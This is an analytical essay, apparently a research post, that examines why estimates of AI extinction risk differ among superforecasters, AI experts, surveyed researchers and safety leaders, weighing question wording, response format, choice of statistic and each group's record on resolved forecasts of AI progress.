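Recruitment also matters for forecasters, even those with good records. Well-known sources of forecasts include Good Judgment Inc., which keeps the official roster of superforecasters; Samotsvety, a small team with strong results in public competitions; and Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts.

After a 2023 forecasting contest, the blogger Scott Alexander named a few forecasters who had done especially well two years in a row, including Samotsvety and Metaculus. A commenter on the tournament's results pointed out that both give higher estimates of catastrophe or extinction from AI than the average superforecaster does. The commenter acknowledged that the sample was tiny, that it depended on whom Alexander happened to notice, and that their own high estimate might have made them more likely to notice the pattern.

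The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration included people with strong forecasting records on both sides, so a strong record is compatible with either view. The collaboration cannot show which view is more common among good forecasters.

Forecasting communities draw people with different interests. People enter geopolitics tournaments to predict elections and wars, whereas Metaculus has long hosted questions about AI, which probably attracts people who already think the subject is important. Members of a community also read one another's reasoning, so their estimates are not independent, and a hundred forecasters from one community provide less information than a hundred spread across ten communities.

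The label "superforecaster" may not have been applied entirely consistently in the tournament either. One participant later wrote that the organisers seemed to have counted them as a superforecaster although they were not one, and another doubted that the selection was strict. A few such cases among 89 people would hardly affect the median.

How much the communities disagree is uncertain because they have seldom answered the same question. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* thought that the tournament's superforecasters and another forecasting group would disagree widely even on an identical question. But the commenter found it hard to work out by how much, because the rules for judging the outcome differed.

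## Separating who was asked from what was asked and when

Experiments that put different questions to similar people can measure the effect of wording on its own.

### Changing the wording for AI researchers

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues assigned the three versions of their extinction question at random, so any difference in answers too large to be chance should come from the wording.

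| What causes extinction or disempowerment | Responses | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The loss-of-control question covers a narrower event than the first one, because AI advances could also destroy humanity in other ways, such as a war fought with AI-designed weapons. The narrower event should therefore get the same probability or a lower one, but respondents gave it a higher one. Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy. A specific story can seem more likely than the general category it belongs to, perhaps because it is easier to imagine. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 round also produced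 medians of 5% and 10% for these two wordings, with only about 150 respondents each.

Depending on the wording, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. The 51.4% must belong to the loss-of-control question, since it is the only one with a median of 10%. A shift of about a tenth of respondents from below 10% to 10% or more was therefore enough to double the median.

Adding a 100-year deadline left the median estimate at 5% and lowered the mean by 1.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Either most researchers who worry about extinction expect it within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

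Respondents to the five-outcome question had to assume that HLMI would exist, and the "extremely bad" outcome is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, so their answers should have been higher than on the main extinction question. The mean was only 9%, little more than half the main question's mean. One possible reason is that respondents who put 50% on disaster had only 50% left for the other four outcomes, a trade-off they don't face when asked about extinction separately.

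Wording had a much larger effect on dates. The 2023 forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI, which covers every task, by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of labour, which covers every occupation, only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at nearly the same time. The gap was not limited to one survey, as it was 77 years in the 2016 round, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

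Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large, but the two sets of questions differed in more than their definitions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

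Estimates even varied with whether the question asked for years or probabilities. Half of the respondents were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated the number of years until HLMI reached each one. The others were given periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and estimated the probabilities. HLMI reached a 50% probability after 17 years in the first group's answers and after 34 years in the second group's.

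### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of question format appeared in the public survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

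The institute then went back to the same people with a list of about ten known probabilities. The list included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents now filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI extinction fell to 1 in 30 million. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the first of these shifts is

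log₁₀(15,000,000 ÷ 20) = 5.9 orders of magnitude.

In a later test, the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that these people may be very poor at judging small probabilities, or may only mean that they consider the risk very low. If the second explanation is right, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million measures a belief about AI. Karger also recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%, so some people evidently use 15% to express a low risk.

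The survey changed the format and the examples at the same time, and readers of the tournament report disagreed about which mattered more. One pointed out that people mostly see odds used for lotteries and other rare events, and percentages used for elections and other events that could easily go either way. Another suspected the examples mattered more, and suggested testing percentages alongside rare events and odds alongside common ones.

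Earlier research suggests that the response scale and the risks shown for comparison both affect estimates. In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, Persoskie and Downs (2015) asked people to estimate unlikely hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the size of the estimates, and showing people other risks for comparison did not weaken that effect. The comparisons did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but they changed estimates for more common hazards less.

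It is unclear whether experts would shift as much as the public did. A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The reader who had blamed the odds format agreed, but replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction would become 0.00038% and the AI experts' 3% would become 0.0003%, so the gap between the groups would disappear. If both groups' estimates fell by the same factor, the ratio between them would stay the same.

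Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers would give radically lower answers after seeing examples of rare risks, since those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. But thinking about AI for years does not amount to practice with very small numbers. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, participants judged how likely psychiatric patients were to harm someone, and their answers depended strongly on the response scale. Professional experience did not remove this effect, which also appeared among forensic clinicians in a second experiment.

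The direct test would be to give superforecasters and AI experts both formats. The institute had not done this when Karger discussed the public survey in 2024. It had listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities among its research topics in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, and by 2024 a project led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Researchers can check such methods on events whose frequency they know, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger said some methods had produced more accurate answers than others, but this result might change with more data. A method that works for lightning might also not work for extinction, where people have no past cases to recall.

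### From 0.38% to 25%

The safety leaders' estimate of 25% is 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, a gap of 1.82 orders of magnitude. Two other groups gave estimates in between, so we can divide the gap into three steps.

| Step | Medians | What changes besides the people | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters to the tournament's AI experts | 0.38% to 3% | Nothing | 7.9 | 0.90 |
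| Those experts to surveyed AI researchers | 3% to 5% | Disempowerment counts, no deadline, one year later | 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Surveyed researchers to safety leaders | 5% to 25% | Any cause counts, deadline of 2100, over two years later | 5 | 0.70 |

The 0.90 in the first step, about half of the total, must come from the people asked. But it still depends on the format, because the two groups might respond differently to odds.

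The second step is small, but it may combine larger effects that partly cancel. Counting disempowerment as well as extinction should raise the answer. If it doubles the answer, the surveyed researchers would have given 2.5% to extinction alone. The wording would then contribute 0.30 orders of magnitude and the change of people −0.08, because the researchers would be slightly less worried than the tournament's experts. The later date probably explains little of this step, because AI researchers gave the same median of 5% to the same question in 2022, the year of the tournament.

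The deadline also seems unimportant for the third step, since the median was still 5% among researchers given a 100-year limit. The scope of the safety leaders' question matters somewhat more, because it covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, not only AI. If other causes accounted for 5 of their 25 percentage points, the comparable figure would be 20%, and the step would shrink from 0.70 to 0.60.

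The remaining difference comes from the people and the date. AI progressed quickly between autumn 2023 and February 2026, and researchers may have become more worried. If a survey in 2026 had found a median of 10% among them, the date would account for 0.30 orders of magnitude and the people for 0.40. The available evidence suggests that the date mattered less than this. Researchers' median for an "extremely bad" outcome was no higher in 2023 than in 2016, and LEAP's experts seemed no more worried about AI catastrophe in 2026 than the tournament's experts had been in 2022. But opinions can change much faster when something prompts people to reconsider. Kestin and Soares report that their Harvard audience's median was 70% after the event, up from the 40% to 60% band about an hour earlier.

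### Other ways to divide the gap

The size of each step depends on the order in which the people and the question change. The tournament provides a clear illustration, because both groups forecast two outcomes for 2100:

| Group | AI extinction | AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humans die) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 3% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of catastrophe is 1.50 orders of magnitude higher than the superforecasters' estimate of extinction. If we change the people first and then the question, the people account for 0.90 orders of magnitude and the question for 0.60. If we change the question first, each accounts for 0.75. Both calculations are correct, and they give different results because the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe and extinction differed by a larger factor than the experts' did.

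The order matters more when the groups are further apart. In the institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI and a 1% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity, while the concerned participants gave 20% and 32%. Changing the question raises the estimate by 0.92 orders of magnitude among the sceptics but by only 0.20 among the concerned participants, who already gave 20% and had little room to go up.

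We cannot run the same check on the whole gap from 0.38% to 25%, because the superforecasters did not answer the safety leaders' question in the tournament. If they had put extinction or disempowerment at 2%, the difference between the questions would account for 0.72 orders of magnitude and everything else for 1.10. At 0.5%, the difference between the questions would account for only 0.12. The superforecasters' answer to the safety leaders' question is therefore the most useful missing number for explaining the gap.

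The steps also depend on which figures are used from the same studies. Karger reports that the median forecasts of extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts at the start of the tournament, before any discussion. The researchers' survey also has figures for more than one wording of the question.

| Figures used | Superforecasters to AI experts | AI experts to researchers | Researchers to safety leaders | Total |
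|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final forecasts and the main wording | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 1.82 |
| First forecasts in the tournament | 1.08 | −0.08 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| Researchers' loss-of-control wording | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 1.82 |

If we use the first forecasts, the tournament's AI experts are slightly more worried than the surveyed researchers. With the loss-of-control wording, the gap between researchers and safety leaders shrinks from 0.70 to 0.40. The gap between superforecasters and AI experts changes the least of the three, as we should expect when both groups answer the same question at the same time.

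Using means instead of medians has a similar effect. The mean was 16.2% among the researchers and 34.1% among the safety leaders, so the third step falls from 0.70 to 0.32 orders of magnitude.

The choice of statistic mattered even more among the tournament's participants. The nonzero annual risks of AI extinction in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* have a mean of 0.120%, a median of 0.0129% and a geometric mean of 0.0055%, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the answers. The mean is 21.8 times the geometric mean, so the choice of average alone can produce a larger gap than the one between superforecasters and AI experts.

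### Dates for human-level AI

Tournament participants also forecast when an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, would exist. According to Karger, the superforecasters' answer was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. The researchers surveyed a year later gave 2047 for HLMI, and the safety leaders gave 2033 for AGI. The safety leaders' date is therefore 27 years earlier than the superforecasters'. The AI experts' date is 14 years earlier than the superforecasters', the researchers' is one year later than the AI experts', and the safety leaders' is 14 years earlier than the researchers'.

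Again, only the first step compares answers to the same question. The survey date matters much more here than it did for extinction. Researchers' date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, while their median for extinction or disempowerment did not change. Another 13-year shift before 2026 would account for almost the whole step from researchers to safety leaders.

LEAP's experts gave a conditional date of 2050 in spring 2026. But if we use them instead of the 2023 researchers, the change in date almost disappears and the last step grows to 17 years, though the definitions still differ.

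The effects of wording are as large as any of these differences. The 69 years between the dates for HLMI and full automation are more than twice the gap between the superforecasters and the safety leaders. Giving the researchers years and asking for probabilities, rather than the reverse, changed their date by 17 years, more than either of the 14-year steps. A gap of a decade or two between two published dates is therefore weak evidence that the people differ unless they answered the same question in the same format.

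### Group medians and individual answers

Two groups can have very different medians even when their members give nearly the same mix of answers. Suppose that in one group of 100 people, 52 put the risk at 1% and 48 put it at 10%, while in another group of 100, 48 put it at 1% and 52 put it at 10%. The medians are 1% and 10%, a tenfold gap, but someone who guessed a person's answer from their group would be right only 52% of the time.

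The tournament's forecasts were spread out more smoothly, but they also overlapped heavily. Over the period from 2023 to 2100, the middle 90% of the nonzero forecasts of AI extinction ran from about one in a million to 37%, or 5.6 orders of magnitude. If the answers formed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a range that wide would imply a standard deviation of about 1.7. Suppose that the superforecasters and the AI experts were each spread out by that much, with medians 0.90 apart. The chance that a randomly chosen AI expert gave a higher estimate than a randomly chosen superforecaster would be

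Φ(0.90 ÷ (1.7 × √2)) = Φ(0.37) = 65%,

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. In two groups of equal size, the label would account for about 7% of the variation in the logarithms of the answers. (This split ignores how unsure each person was, unlike the breakdown of the economists' growth forecasts.)

A few people who gave extremely small probabilities may make the typical spread look wider than it was. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude instead, the AI expert would give the higher estimate 74% of the time, and the label would account for 17% of the variation. Either way, most of the variation is between people with the same label.

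Some of the variation between individual answers may not reflect stable opinions. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely might write 0.1% one day and 0.001% the next, a hundredfold difference. Such noise makes individual answers hard to predict, but it largely cancels out in the median of a big enough group. A gap between two groups' medians can therefore be real even if it barely helps predict what a particular person thinks.

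The label is more informative when a group's members agree. The middle half of the safety leaders' answers ran from 14% to 50%, a factor of only 3.6, and nobody answered below 5%. Knowing that someone was in that group would have ruled out the answers that half of the superforecasters gave. Even so, at least a quarter of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 answered 19% or more, which is higher than the least worried quarter of the safety leaders answered.

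## What resolved forecasts show about each group's accuracy

When groups disagree about an unprecedented danger, one way to choose between them is to check how accurately each has predicted events whose outcomes are now known. Superforecasters earned that label by forecasting accurately, though mostly on political and economic questions. The short-range questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and LEAP's forecasts of AI progress now allow a test more closely related to AI risk.

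### The tournament's first 38 results

The 38 tournament questions with known outcomes by mid-2025 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute scored participants' accuracy and found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

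Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on both. On these short-range questions, combining many forecasts mattered much more than which group they came from. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, an improvement more than five times as large as the accuracy gap between the groups. Weak evidence suggests that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

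A tie on overall accuracy can still hide large differences on particular subjects, because the result depends on the mix of questions. Squared error, a common scoring rule, shows how. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their squared errors on that question would be

(1 − 0.023)² = 0.955 and (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835,

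so the experts would do better by 0.12. Now suppose that on another question superforecasters say 1%, experts say 10%, and the event does not happen. The superforecasters would do better by 0.01. A dozen questions like that would cancel the experts' advantage on the Olympiad.

### AI and climate technology

The institute published each group's probabilities for four AI results. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

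| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results count as separate evidence. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the experts' forecasts would have given the actual results about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters' forecasts did. But all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so someone who underestimated one would probably underestimate the others. If the four are treated as a single result, the factor is closer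 to three.

The experts made larger errors than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect some general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI.

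### LEAP's forecasts and later events

LEAP began collecting forecasts in mid-2025, and AI progress has already exceeded several of those for 2030 or later. One of these concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2030. The median for 2040 was 60%, but Murphy and colleagues found that a quarter of experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

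On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, found with the company's AI model Claude. The journalist Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This fits the "substantially assist" part of the question. OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, also on the list, in September.

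The proof came about a quarter of the way from the survey to the end of 2030. If the experts' 20% had been spread evenly over that period, the chance of success by then would have been

1 − 0.8^(1/4) = 5.4%.

One such surprise is compatible with good judgement, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. But the errors on other AI questions were in the same direction.

The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98% on the revised version of Tier 4, which is harder than Tiers 1 to 3. The model can therefore almost certainly score above 75% on those easier tiers, four years before the forecast date.

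In LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, experts forecast how many of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the best AI system would solve. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than that combined total, but the forecast was still too low.

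The clearest comparison between groups comes from METR's "time horizon", which measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to show how an AI system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. When LEAP's eighth wave opened in April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

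In November METR updated its measure with much longer tasks and found that growth had continued. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The working week is probably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure, so it should not be compared directly with the forecasts. But METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80%. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months from May, it would have passed 3.5 hours within three weeks and would be about

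3.1 × 2^(7.8 ÷ 3.6) = 14 hours

at the end of December, four times what experts and superforecasters expected. It would have reached eight hours in October 2026. Even the superforecasters, who gave the earliest date of the three groups, had not expected that until 2028.

These comparisons exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate AI. Fast progress can prove as early as 2026 that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but nobody can prove that one was too high until 2030. The experts' forecast for self-driving taxis, for example, may turn out to be too high.

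High test scores also do not guarantee equal progress in ordinary work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the figure from OpenAI's internal data on real work and 41 times as long as the figure from Google's. LEAP's panelists may have been too cautious about tasks with checkable answers but closer to right about other tasks.

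### Predictions by AI safety specialists

Nobody has scored a representative group of AI safety specialists on such questions, but some specialists have published predictions and later reviewed them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. By March, the estimate for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative.

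Specialists have also taken seriously some scenarios of fast progress that did not happen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having found reasonably compelling arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

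Even a single prediction can look right or wrong depending on the measure. *AI 2027*, a scenario by specialists at the AI Futures Project, described AI systems rapidly taking over AI research. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work at the project, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if that is right, AI is already speeding up research by as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. They called the acceleration very unexpected. But Naam calculated that the scenario's task horizons were more than 110 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's data on real work.

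### Whose record should count

Superforecasters have been well calibrated across many subjects, meaning that events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. This helps with a question on which nobody has direct experience, and it gives some protection against enthusiasm for one's own field. The climate forecasts illustrate the benefit.

There is less evidence that superforecasters beat specialists, and the tournament's near-tie is consistent with this. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a research review, found surprisingly few studies that test the question, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. The review also calls it a misconception that superforecasters outperformed intelligence analysts by 30%. That result came from the Good Judgment Project's best method for combining forecasts, so it is weak evidence of how individual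 superforecasters compare with individual analysts.

Specialists' knowledge of the subject and their smaller errors on AI in 2022 are reasons to prefer their forecasts of AI progress from that year. These reasons are weaker for today's forecasts, because by spring 2026 LEAP's superforecasters expected progress on METR's measure to be at least as fast as the experts did. Discounting superforecasters' current forecasts because of their 2022 errors could penalize them for mistakes they may have already corrected. On extinction, though, their most widely quoted estimate is still the 0.38% from 2022.

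For a more direct test, the institute set aside group labels, divided the tournament's participants into quarters by short-run accuracy, and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the case for low AI risk estimates based on reciprocal scoring, because participants who gave lower estimates were better at predicting others' answers but not at predicting events.

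The absence of a correlation is not strong evidence that skill and risk estimates are unrelated. Thirty-eight questions, many of them about events that nearly everyone thought unlikely, give a noisy measure of skill, and noise hides correlations. Suppose the true correlation between skill and low risk estimates is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores reflects skill. The expected correlation in the data would be

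0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15,

which is about the smallest that would count as significant with 169 participants. The study would miss a real relationship of that size about half the time.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

People who predict AI's abilities well may still be poor judges of whether those abilities will lead to disaster. Accurately forecasting results on a mathematics benchmark does not show that someone can predict how governments will respond to dangerous systems or judge how hard it is to kill most of humanity.

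It is unclear how much someone who underestimated AI progress should raise their estimate of the risk, because the same error could justify almost no change or a very large one. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration gave AI a 90% chance of surpassing people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, and gave existential catastrophe a 0.12% chance. If they became certain that AI would do this and nothing else changed, their estimate would rise only to 0.13% (0.12% ÷ 0.9). But the speed of progress may also matter. LEAP's experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid progress up to 2030 as with slow progress. If superforecasters reacted as strongly, one who gave the 2022 median of 2.13% while certain of slow progress would give 10.7% on becoming certain of rapid progress. That is close to the AI experts' 12%.

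Waiting until 2050 will not settle which group is more accurate either, unless a catastrophe happens. In 2022 superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 0.73% chance, and AI experts gave it 5%. If none happens, the superforecasters will have given the actual outcome a 99.27% chance and the experts 95%, a ratio of only 1.045. Someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would then be 51% confident in the superforecasters. By comparison, the Olympiad medal alone favoured the experts by a factor of 3.7.

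Forecasts of smaller disasters will be easier to check, but they may not show which group is more accurate. In LEAP's ninth wave, experts and superforecasters gave similar probabilities, 62% and 70%, to the smaller AI-driven disaster, so neither group will score much better than the other whatever happens.

More of the tournament's questions are due to resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave it, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.
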